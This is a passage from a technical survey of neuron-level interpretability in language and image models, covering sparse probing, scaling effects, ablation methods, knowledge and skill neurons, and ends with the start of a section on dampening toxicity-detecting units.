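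Class balance has a similar effect. Suppose a neuron fires on every positive example and on 10% of the negatives. Its F1 is 0.95 if half the examples are positive, 0.71 if 11% are, and 0.17 if 1% are. The rarer the feature, the more neurons a probe will seem to need to rule out false positives.

A poor selection method can also make a feature look more distributed than it is. In the earlier example with neurons A, B and C, mean difference selects the two duplicates first. Accuracy therefore stays flat from k = 1 to k = 2 and reaches 1 only at k = 3, although two neurons are enough.

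Redundancy can produce a flat curve or a slowly rising one. If several neurons carry the same clean signal, the curve is flat from k = 1, even though the model may use all of them. If each carries the signal with independent noise, the curve rises slowly because averaging more neurons reduces the noise, and this happens even when no neuron has a second meaning. For example, suppose the feature raises every neuron's activation by 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the classes are balanced. One neuron then gives an accuracy of 84%, four give 97.7% and nine give 99.9%.

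*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) found partial redundancy of this kind in a group of six neurons labeled "an + vowel". It tested all 64 combinations of keeping or ablating each neuron and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The neurons contributed unequally, but a few of the others could replace even the strongest.

When a feature is spread widely enough across a layer, a probe can detect it from almost any set of neurons. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained probes on random subsets of the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of ResNet50, an image model. The probes needed about 10% of the neurons to keep 90% of the full layer's performance on a task with ten kinds of object, but about 80% to do so on a task with 102 kinds of flower.

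Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes to tell ordinary sentences from versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled, and compared selected hidden-state coordinates with random ones. About ten selected coordinates were enough for the probes to work well on a standard grammar benchmark. Random coordinates also carried some of the signal, which suggests that information about grammaticality is not confined to those ten. The advantage of selected coordinates over random ones was largest when the sets were smallest.

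The number of neurons selected can vary severalfold even for the same model and questions. In Gemma 3 4B, Gao and colleagues selected about 35 neurons that predict hallucinations on TriviaQA, while Cavus and colleagues, using different labels and a different penalty, selected nine. A single run can also understate how many neurons are suitable. When Blicharz and Grunwald looked in BERT for signs of GPT-4's writing, each run selected about 74 coordinates, but 15 runs together selected 106 different ones.

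## How neuron encoding changes with model size

A larger model has more neurons, so it could dedicate individual neurons to more concepts. It could also use the extra neurons for new concepts or finer versions of old ones. Researchers have studied this by training the same sparse probes on models of different sizes and by counting how many neurons a model needs on each token.

### The same probes on seven Pythia models

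The Pythia family suits such a comparison because EleutherAI trained every model for the same number of steps on the same text in the same order. Differences between the models therefore don't come from the data. In the sweeps over k by Gurnee and colleagues, features were on average readable from fewer neurons as the models grew from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but the trend varied a lot with the type of feature:

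| Type of feature | Neurons a probe needs as the model grows |
|---|---|
| Programming languages, facts about people | Fewer |
| Parts of speech, compound words | About the same |
| Some of the simplest properties of a token's text | More |

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" also compares the F1 of the best single neuron for each feature across model sizes. Some features had a good neuron only in the larger models, and others only in the smaller ones. For many features, F1 stayed the same or went up and down with no clear pattern. Because there was only one model of each size, we can't tell how much of this variation is due to the random starting weights.

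The flat result for compound words is only weak evidence that model size has no effect, because single neurons separated those datasets almost perfectly and larger models had little room to do better.

The score at k = 1 can also rise for reasons other than a concept getting its own neuron. For example, the larger model may have learned more facts. A small model that never learned that someone was a journalist can't encode that fact in any number of neurons. If the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 at k = 1 and from 0.7 to 0.9 at k = 256, the larger model has learned more about the feature, but a probe on one neuron still scores 0.1 lower than a probe on 256.

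Another possible explanation is that the larger model has more neurons to choose from. Suppose the neurons' scores for some feature followed a bell curve and differed only by chance. The best of 12,288 neurons would typically be about 3.8 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 524,288 about 4.6. But this advantage applies to every type of feature, so it can't explain why scores improved for programming languages and not for parts of speech.

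### Learning rarer features

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that two processes produce these mixed results. One comes from a theory of why larger models predict text better. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, called quanta. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarizes their hypothesis in three parts: networks learn discrete computations that reduce the loss, they learn the most useful ones first, and how often quanta are used falls off as a power law.

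Together, these assumptions explain why loss falls smoothly with size even though each quantum is either learned or not. Let $p_i$ be the share of predictions that need quantum $i$, with the most frequently used quantum first, and suppose that

$$p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}.$$

If each missing quantum adds the same amount of loss whenever a prediction needs it, a model that has learned the first $n$ quanta has a remaining loss proportional to

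$$\sum_{i>n} i^{-(1+\alpha)}\approx\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

This is a power law in $n$. With $\alpha=1$, a model with ten times as many quanta has about a tenth of the remaining loss. Michaud and colleagues used the gradients of language models to group predictions that seem to need the same skill. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly follow a power law with the exponent the theory predicts.

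Parts of speech matter for nearly every token, so even the smallest Pythia model should learn them, and larger models should add little. A particular person's occupation matters for very few tokens, so only larger models should learn it. The results for parts of speech and for facts about people match these predictions. But the hypothesis covers what a model learns, not how many neurons it uses, so applying it to sparse probes requires assuming that a model that learns a feature also tends to dedicate a neuron to it.

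Later work has questioned whether frequency alone determines the order of learning. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls over training. The paper's alternative "Domino" model does not have this gap. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists other accounts in which a skill depends on simpler ones, so a model may have to learn a common skill's prerequisites first. If those accounts are right, a feature's frequency is only a rough guide to the model size at which it first appears.

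### Broad neurons that split

The other process, neuron splitting, has the opposite effect on the scores. A small model might have one neuron for any token in capital letters. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model could instead have separate neurons for capitals in abbreviations, in Python constants, and in shouting on the internet. A general neuron would then be less useful, and a probe for capital letters would need several neurons to do what one did before.

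Suppose that of every 100 tokens in capitals, 50 are abbreviations, 30 are constants and 20 are shouting, and that the larger model has a separate neuron that detects each kind perfectly. A one-neuron probe for capitals would pick the abbreviation neuron and have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. With two neurons the F1 would be 0.889, and with three it would be 1.

Now suppose the researcher had labeled only the abbreviations, and had included other tokens in capitals among the negative examples. The small model's neuron fires on all 100 tokens, half of them wrongly, while the larger model's abbreviation neuron is exactly right:

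| Label in the dataset | Small model, k = 1 | Larger model, k = 1 | Larger model, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any token in capitals | 1 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Abbreviation in capitals | 0.667 | 1 | 1 |

The larger model seems to spread the concept over more neurons on the first dataset but to have gained a dedicated neuron on the second, even though the neurons are the same in both cases and only the labels differ. A fixed probing dataset therefore doesn't measure all models by the same standard, because the score depends on how closely its labels match the level of detail at which each model divides up its input. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this may make it hard to reuse datasets across model sizes.

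If a feature has split, different neurons should fire on different positive examples, as with any other union of subtypes. Testing each model with both broad and narrow labels would also help reveal splitting.

Gurnee and colleagues did not trace any neuron from one model size to the next, so splitting remains their interpretation. They suggest testing it directly by training a probe to predict a broad neuron's activation from the sum of a few narrower ones. Better evidence comes from image models. Cammarata describes versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, in which smaller versions have one neuron for cars in general and larger ones have many neurons for specific kinds of car. It is not known whether language models do this as regularly.

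A broad neuron can also disappear without splitting. Voita and colleagues found that smaller models in the OPT family have sets of neurons that indicate a range of positions in the text, while larger models handle position less explicitly. A probe for whether a token is among the first hundred might therefore do worse in a larger model even if no narrower neurons had replaced the old ones.

### How many neurons a model needs at once

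In November 2026, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model needs on each token, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For every token, it kept the neurons with the strongest activations, set the rest to zero and measured the loss. It then found the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss within 2.9%, a limit based on the rise Tigges and colleagues had reported for one Qwen model.

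In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), the share fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
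| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The increases cannot be compared between families, because the Gemma models cover a 100-fold range of sizes and the Granite models only a fourfold range.

These counts don't measure how many neurons encode one concept. Many features are present at any token, including its language, its part of speech, the topic and the position in the sentence. A model might need 1,000 neurons because 1,000 features are present and each has one neuron, or because 100 features are present and each is spread over ten. The count per token is the same in both cases, but a sparse probe for one of those features would reach its best score at k = 1 in the first case and might need k = 10 in the second.

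However, the counts rule out the splitting of broad neurons into narrow ones as the only difference between the smaller and larger Gemma models. If it were, the number of neurons needed per token would hardly change. A token in capitals, for example, would activate one of three narrow neurons instead of one broad one. The share would then have fallen 36-fold, to about 1%. It fell by less than half, so larger models must also use more neurons on the same text. They may represent more features of each token, or represent each feature with more neurons. The latter would fit the much smaller effect of ablating a French neuron in the largest Pythia model.

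The loss limit may account for part of the increase. It allows the loss to rise by 2.9%, which is a smaller amount for larger models because they start with a lower loss. A model with a loss of 3 is allowed a rise of 0.087, but one with a loss of 2 is allowed only 0.058. The limit is therefore stricter for larger models, which makes the fall in their share more impressive and the rise in their number less so.

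Other measurements support the falling share. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues measured the largest share of activations they could set to zero in each model while keeping 99% of its original accuracy on tasks such as answering science questions. The share they could zero tended to rise with model size in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, though size alone did not determine it, and it varied considerably from task to task.

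The trend may not hold for every architecture. *Sparsing Law* (2024) studied models with ReLU neurons and found that, among models with similar width-to-depth ratios, the share of inactive neurons approached a limit over training that was only weakly related to model size. Deeper, narrower models had more inactive neurons, up to a point. Larger models in a family often have different width-to-depth ratios from smaller ones, so some of the apparent effect of size could be due to this difference.

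### Mixture-of-experts models

Size also means something different in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. It may have 30 billion parameters but use only 3 billion at a time. *The Expert Strikes Back* compared such models with dense ones on 58 concepts, with k from 1 to 64. The mixture-of-experts models scored higher, and the gap was widest at k = 1, where expert neurons often scored close to the maximum. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, clearly beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. The paper concludes that sparse routing explains the difference better than size does. Among the mixture-of-experts models, scores were highest in those whose router, the component that assigns tokens to experts, chose the smallest fraction of experts. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*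 (2026) also found that mixture-of-experts models scored higher on features related to personalization, with a wide gap at k = 1.

However, *The Expert Strikes Back* tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it, which could raise the scores. The paper balanced positive and negative examples before this filtering, so they may have been unbalanced afterwards. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are code, a probe that labels everything as code has an F1 of 0.947 without using any neuron. Filtering also shrinks the data. In a model that sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, an average expert would get about 312 of the 5,000 examples, with 78 of them for testing. Across many tests this small, some scores will be high by chance, and picking the best result favors those scores.

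The study by inneratom-ai found further evidence that routing accounts for part of the effect. It called a neuron selective if its strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens their router sent them. In two models, the researchers grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for clustering similar items, instead of the router. The neurons then looked almost as selective, which means much of their selectivity came from grouping the tokens.

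This may not matter to someone who wants to understand the model as it runs, because a neuron that would respond to both "return" and "Paris" is never activated by "Paris" if the router sends it only code. But it does matter for the claim that training gives expert neurons cleaner meanings, since a dense model's neurons might look just as clean on a similarly narrow selection of text.

### Families and sizes still to test

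Gurnee and colleagues' comparison covers only Pythia, a family of fairly small models without gated neurons. They considered it unlikely that their results were specific to this family but did not rule it out. The 23-model study includes newer families, but its dense models have at most 27 billion parameters, and it did not probe for concepts. It also has not yet repeated the k-means check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Tigges and colleagues studied and whose routing depends much less on the current token.

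There is even less evidence on the largest models. *The Expert Strikes Back* left out models the size of DeepSeek-V3 for lack of computing power. Cammarata reports that most neurons are understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but a neuron can be understandable without being the only one that encodes its concept. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether such findings apply to their unreleased architectures. Testing a range of k values with both broad and narrow labels, on all sizes of a family such as Gemma 3, would show whether the Pythia results extend to gated neurons.

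## Testing selected neurons by ablation and by setting their activation

A probe reads activations without changing them, so its score can't show whether a neuron affects the model's output. A network uses a neuron for a task if changing the neuron's activation, and then running the rest of the network normally, changes the output on that task. The effect can be large or small, and a neuron that affects the output for one sentence may not affect it for another.

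A set of neurons is necessary for a behavior if the behavior fails when a researcher ablates the set, and sufficient if the behavior continues when the researcher ablates all the other neurons. The set is specific if changing it doesn't affect other behavior. Suppose two neurons each activate at 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural, and the model writes a plural verb if their sum is at least 1. Each neuron is then sufficient, and neither is necessary. If the sum had to reach 2, each would be necessary and neither would be sufficient.

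Some researchers also call a neuron sufficient when switching it on produces a behavior in text where that behavior would not otherwise occur. This is a different claim, because such a neuron may contribute little to the behavior in normal text.

### Ways to change an activation

Zero ablation removes everything a neuron contributes, including any part that is the same for every input. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 7 on French tokens and 5 on all others. Only the difference of 2 carries information, but later layers may depend on the constant 5, so zeroing the neuron could also harm predictions on English text. Mean ablation sets the neuron to its average activation (5.2 if a tenth of the tokens are French), which removes the information and keeps the constant.

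However, the average may be a value the neuron never takes. A neuron that activates at 10 on a tenth of tokens and 0 on the rest has an average of 1. If a later neuron responds to anything above 0.5, mean ablation will activate it on every token. This may be why Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found mean ablation more damaging than zero ablation in an image classifier. Its units used a ReLU, so zero was a normal value for them. Arora and colleagues mainly use mean ablation, and note that zeroing may produce activations outside the normal range.

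Resampled ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. The new value is one the neuron actually takes, but it can introduce false information. For example, giving a French neuron its activation from an English passage signals that the text is English, which may do more harm than no signal at all. Results vary from draw to draw, so the researcher has to average over many draws.

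Scaling multiplies a neuron's activation by a factor, so it has no effect where the activation is zero. Testing what happens when the neuron is active in the wrong context therefore requires setting its activation to a chosen value.

| Intervention | What a null result leaves open | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | Other neurons may carry the same signal, or the activation was near zero already | The output depends on the neuron, perhaps only on its constant part |
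| Set to the mean | Other neurons may carry the same signal, or the activation was near its mean already | The output depends on how the neuron varies, unless the mean is itself an unusual value |
| Resample | The replacement may have carried the same information | The output responds to the neuron's signal, though the harm may come from a false signal |
| Scale | The neuron may have been inactive on these inputs | The output depends on the strength of the signal |
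| Fix at a value | The value may have been too weak to outweigh other neurons | The neuron can push the output this way, though it may not do so in normal text |

### Controls

Damaging almost any part of a network does some harm, so a positive result needs to be compared with the effect of ablating other neurons, usually the same number chosen at random from the same layer. The layer matters because Morcos and colleagues found that ablations did more damage in early layers than in later ones in all three of their networks. The random neurons should also have activations of similar size, since zeroing a nearly inactive neuron changes little. Without such a comparison, the small effect of suppressing H-Neurons on accuracy would have looked more than twice as large as it was.

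Random neurons are unlikely to include near-copies of the selected ones, so correlated neurons need a separate test. The researcher can ablate the selected neuron, then the neurons most correlated with it, then all of them together. If only the joint ablation hurts performance, the group carries the signal redundantly and no single neuron is necessary.

To test specificity, the researcher repeats the intervention on unrelated tasks. They should also check that the model's output is still fluent, particularly after forcing neurons to high values. A model that produces gibberish will fail at subject-verb agreement whether or not those neurons are involved in it.

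### Selective units in image models

Morcos and colleagues tested whether units that respond to one class matter more than others. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map, meaning the output of one filter across the image. They scored each unit by

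$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the average activation for the class that activates the unit most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average over all other classes. The score is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. They then set each unit to zero and measured the loss on test images.

A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage ablating it did. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Replacing the selectivity score with mutual information gave similar results. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units might be a misleading way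 to understand a network.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the result depends on what one measures. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they ablated a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Averaging over all classes hides such effects, because even a 50-point drop on a single class would lower overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

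For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer of this network, ablating that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop among 365 classes will be partly due to chance, but chance would also produce large gains, and the largest gains were slight, so it probably explains little of this. Ablating more selective units also tended to lower accuracy more on the worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues agreed with the original finding about overall accuracy, so the two papers don't conflict. Sparse probing studies should therefore measure the effect of an ablation where the feature is present, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they ablated a French neuron and compared the loss on French with the loss on other text.

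Even a well-measured ablation can show only that a trained network depends on a unit, not that the network had to develop selective units. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by penalizing class selectivity during training. They found that networks don't need class selectivity and that it sometimes impairs them. But these experiments all concern the classes a network was trained to output, and Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that features might behave differently.

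### Redundancy and compensation

When Gurnee and colleagues ablated, one at a time, neurons for a person's gender, occupation or whether the person is alive, the model's answers hardly changed. They gave two possible explanations: the neurons are redundant, or they only respond to a fact the model computed earlier.

Ablating all the predictive neurons together would help distinguish these explanations. The answers should get much worse if the neurons are redundant with one another, but not if they only respond to a fact computed earlier. A third possibility is that the model uses the first name directly when answering a question about gender. The probes read activations only at the surname, to avoid clues from first names.

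*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes the same point about redundancy in its review of conflicting results from image models. In one study, ablating units one at a time suggested that selective units were unimportant, but ablating many units cumulatively suggested that selectivity was beneficial.

Some training methods encourage a network to store the same information in several units. Dropout does this by switching off random units during training. Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers with dropout and found that accuracy on the training images barely fell until they had ablated about the same fraction of units as dropout had switched off. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in networks that had memorized random labels than in networks trained on real labels.

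A network can also compensate for an ablation as it runs, which researchers often call self-repair. Ablating a neuron alters the residual stream that later layers take as input, so their outputs change too. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the logit of "she" (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities), and a later neuron adds 1.5 only when that logit is still low. Ablating the first neuron removes 2, but the later neuron then adds 1.5, so the logit falls by only 0.5.

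To detect this, a researcher can repeat the ablation while holding all later layers at their normal activations, as Quirke and colleagues did to isolate the direct effect of a German neuron. In the example, the direct effect is −2. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests compensation. If both effects are close to zero, the neuron probably does little on these inputs.

### Knowledge neurons

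Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, selected neurons by their effect on an answer instead of by probing. They gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", covering 27,738 facts and 34 relations. Let $P(a)$ be the probability of the correct answer when neuron $j$ has the activation $a$ and everything before it is unchanged, and let $\bar a_j$ be its normal activation. The neuron's attribution score is

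$$\bar a_j\int_0^1 P'(t\,\bar a_j)\,dt = P(\bar a_j)-P(0).$$

For each prompt, they kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one. They then kept only the neurons that met this threshold on most of the prompts for the same fact, adjusting the required share until the average was between two and five neurons per fact. This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts about different relations shared 0.09.

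Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen for high activation lowered the probability by less than 2% in both cases. But by the equation, a neuron's score is the probability lost when that neuron alone is set to zero. Selecting neurons by this score almost guarantees that zeroing them will lower the probability, so the 29% drop is weak evidence that they store the fact.

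Other tests depended less on how the neurons were selected. The neurons were much more active on web text that linked the two parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, than on text that mentioned only the first. Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by changing the neurons' output vectors. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. To erase a whole relation, they set the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero. For people's occupations, this raised perplexity by 128%, compared with 4% on other relations.

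*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same selection method to grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, the method found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of other plural words too, including "two", "both" and "several", which were not used to find the neuron.

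It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun but appears more often with a plural one. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than encoding a rule of grammar. They draw the same conclusion about facts, and propose that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

They also object that the interventions rarely change the answer. On four tests of determiner-noun agreement, zeroing the selected neurons reduced accuracy by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the desired answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

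This is good evidence that the fact isn't stored in just four neurons, but it doesn't show that the neurons are unimportant. Whether an answer flips depends on the model's initial confidence. If the correct word has a probability of 0.95, a 29% reduction leaves it at 0.67, still far above any alternative. If it starts at 0.40 and its closest rival has 0.35, the same reduction changes the answer. Researchers should therefore report both the change in probability and the share of answers that flip.

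Niu and colleagues raised a further objection using ROME, a method that edits MLP weights instead of activations. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". A model that has stored a fact should be able to complete it in both directions, so a claim about stored knowledge needs tests on reversed and reworded questions.

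### Skill neurons

In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) began with what was in effect a one-neuron probe. They adapted RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to seven classification tasks by prompt tuning, which trains a few artificial input tokens and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They used each neuron's average activation on an artificial token as a threshold, then measured how accurately they could predict the label from whether the neuron's activation was above or below it. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, the best neuron was 91.6% accurate, compared with 91.8% for the prompt-tuned model.

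They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to growing numbers of neurons. Disturbing the most predictive neurons lowered accuracy much more than disturbing random ones. To test specificity, they also disturbed neurons selected for other tasks. On a dataset of tweets labeled for sentiment, disturbing neurons selected from movie reviews lowered accuracy more than disturbing neurons selected for unrelated tasks, such as sorting news by topic. The skill neurons also mattered in models adapted by two other methods, so prompt tuning had probably not created them.

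Adding the same amount of noise to every neuron can swamp one whose activation normally varies by 0.05 and barely affect one whose activation varies by 5. Morcos and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling the noise to each unit's variance.

Wang and colleagues' neurons passed a test that Gurnee and colleagues' neurons for facts about people had failed. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues disturbed many neurons at once, which left fewer others to compensate. Another is that their labels came from the task the model was performing, and a neuron that predicts the answer the model is about to give is more likely to affect that answer than one that predicts a property of a name in the input.

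### Expert units

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, tested whether switching on a few units could make a model write about a concept. They collected sentences for 1,641 concepts, each defined by one meaning of a word, and ranked units by how well their highest activation in a sentence separated positive from negative examples. The units were outputs of the linear layers in both the attention and MLP parts of each transformer block, 414,720 in total for GPT-2 large.

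To induce a concept, they fixed the top k units at their average values for when the concept is present, regardless of the input. When they did this with the top 50 units for "football", GPT-2 large's continuation of an abstract about transformer models mentioned a "skill coach" and "shooting skills".

In a follow-up, *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (2021), the same researchers varied k, the number of units they set, for the concept "bird" after the opening "Once upon a time". With 40 units, the sample did not mention birds. With 60 it described house sparrows, and with 200 it broke down into "bird bird bird". Setting more units strengthened the concept until the text stopped making sense, so choosing k only by counting the word "bird" would have selected the worst setting. The method could also separate two meanings of "lead", the metal and an advantage in a race. Setting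 as few as three units was enough to steer a 345-million-parameter model.

These experiments show that units chosen for detecting a concept can also make the model write about it, which detection alone doesn't guarantee. They don't show that the model normally relies on those units to write about birds. A unit whose output raises the probability of "bird" will do so when forced to a high value, even if other units contribute more in normal text. Ablating the same units in passages about birds would test whether the model relies on them.

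### A set that is sufficient for agreement

Arora and colleagues tested sufficiency and necessity together. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", each paired with a version that differs in grammatical number. Their measure, $m$, was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. They ranked neurons on 300 pairs for each of four sentence patterns and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 new pairs.

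For a set of neurons $C$, let $m(C)$ be the average result when all neurons outside $C$ have their mean activation. Let $\bar C$ be the neurons outside $C$, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the empty set. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A faithfulness of 1 means that the set is sufficient. Despite its name, completeness is best at 0, which means the remaining neurons can't do the task without the set. In the example of two neurons that can each produce a plural verb, either one alone scores 1 on both measures, the best faithfulness but the worst completeness. Reporting both measures reveals backup neurons that a test of sufficiency would miss.

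The attribution method, RelP, multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the paired sentences by a gradient. It calculates the gradient after replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that match them on that input. With this method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb. One neuron at two token positions counts as two. The counts cover only the MLPs, so attention could still carry information between tokens.

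Choosing between singular and plural verbs in these sentences therefore didn't require several hundred thousand other neurons. The measure compares only two verb forms, so the result doesn't mean that 200 neurons are enough to generate the sentence.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

The researchers also examined how the instruction-trained version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model might first identify Texas and then its capital, or go straight from Dallas to Austin. Attribution identified 257 important neurons for this question. The researchers selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas, one for the idea of a state and one for naming a capital.

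They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas group, which had only two neurons, made the model name the capital of a different state, which suggests that the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Scaling the group for the idea of a state did not, possibly because those neurons are redundant or because their description is wrong.

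For a broader test, they took one neuron from the group for naming a capital and scaled it on all 50 questions in their dataset. This changed the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions. The neuron thus affects the step from state to capital for many states, and this test is better evidence of its role than a single question about Dallas.

### Choosing between probing and attribution

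A probe needs labels for a property of the input, while attribution needs an output to explain, such as the choice between "is" and "are". Probing can therefore find neurons that slightly affect many predictions, such as those for French or legal text, without the researcher having to choose one prediction. Attribution can find neurons that matter for an answer even if nobody would have thought to label what they respond to. It may be hard to say what such neurons represent, and the six groups in the Dallas example include only 23 of its 257 neurons.

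Probing and attribution also fail in different ways. A probe may select a neuron that the model doesn't use, while attribution may miss a neuron if another neuron can do the same job. In the example of two neurons that can each produce a plural verb, a probe would give both a perfect score, but Dai and colleagues' score is zero for both because removing either one changes nothing.

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues thought gradient-based methods were too slow to locate features precisely in large models. Dai and colleagues' method took about 13 seconds per fact even in BERT. RelP needs only one backward pass (the calculation of gradients) per input, so speed is now a weaker reason to prefer probing.

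Probing is better for monitoring a model or learning what its neurons represent, while attribution is better for explaining or changing a particular answer. To test whether the model uses a concept, a researcher can combine the two methods by finding candidate neurons with a probe, including near-duplicates, and then ablating them individually and together to see whether outputs that should depend on the concept change.

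## Neurons for toxicity, bias and safety behavior

If only a few neurons produced a model's insults or stereotypes, developers could switch them off and leave the rest of the model alone. They would also know which neurons to protect if only a few produced its refusals of harmful requests. Researchers have searched for both kinds of neurons, using methods that include one-neuron classifiers and comparisons of a model before and after safety training. The sets they report range from a single neuron to more than half of a model's MLP neurons.

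### Turning down the units that detect toxic text

In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) used expert units to suppress toxicity, where earlier work had used them to make GPT-2 write about birds. The units were outputs of linear layers outside attention, read before any nonlinearity. They recorded each unit's highest value on each of 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Jigsaw, a labeled collection of Wikipedia comments. They then scored each unit by how well these values separated the two groups, measured by AUROC.

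Setting the best detectors in MPT-7B to zero reduced toxicity slightly, but zeroing more than about 2,000 units raised both perplexity and toxicity. Halving the values was gentler and worked with up to about 4,000 units. At best, this kind of dampening cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92. Dampening random units raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged.

The best number of units differed between models, so the final method, AURA, multiplies every unit that has an AUROC above 0.5 by

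$$\alpha_j=1-2\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_j-0.5).$$

A unit with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half of its value, and a perfect detector keeps none. The researchers measured toxicity on completions of RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that often lead to toxic text. They measured the cost by perplexity on Wikipedia and average performance on five question-answering and common-sense tasks:

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | Average on five tasks |
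|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 → 0.289 | 29.07 → 28.11 | 0.389 → 0.389 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 → 0.180 | 9.00 → 9.52 | 0.504 → 0.480 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 → 0.218 | 5.98 → 7.96 | 0.531 → 0.529 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.380 → 0.173 | 6.24 → 6.96 | 0.572 → 0.572 |

Zeroing a carefully chosen number of units reduced toxicity even more in the two models with gated neurons, to 0.131 in Llama 2 and 0.103 in Mistral. However, it also lowered Llama 2's average on the five tasks to 0.489.

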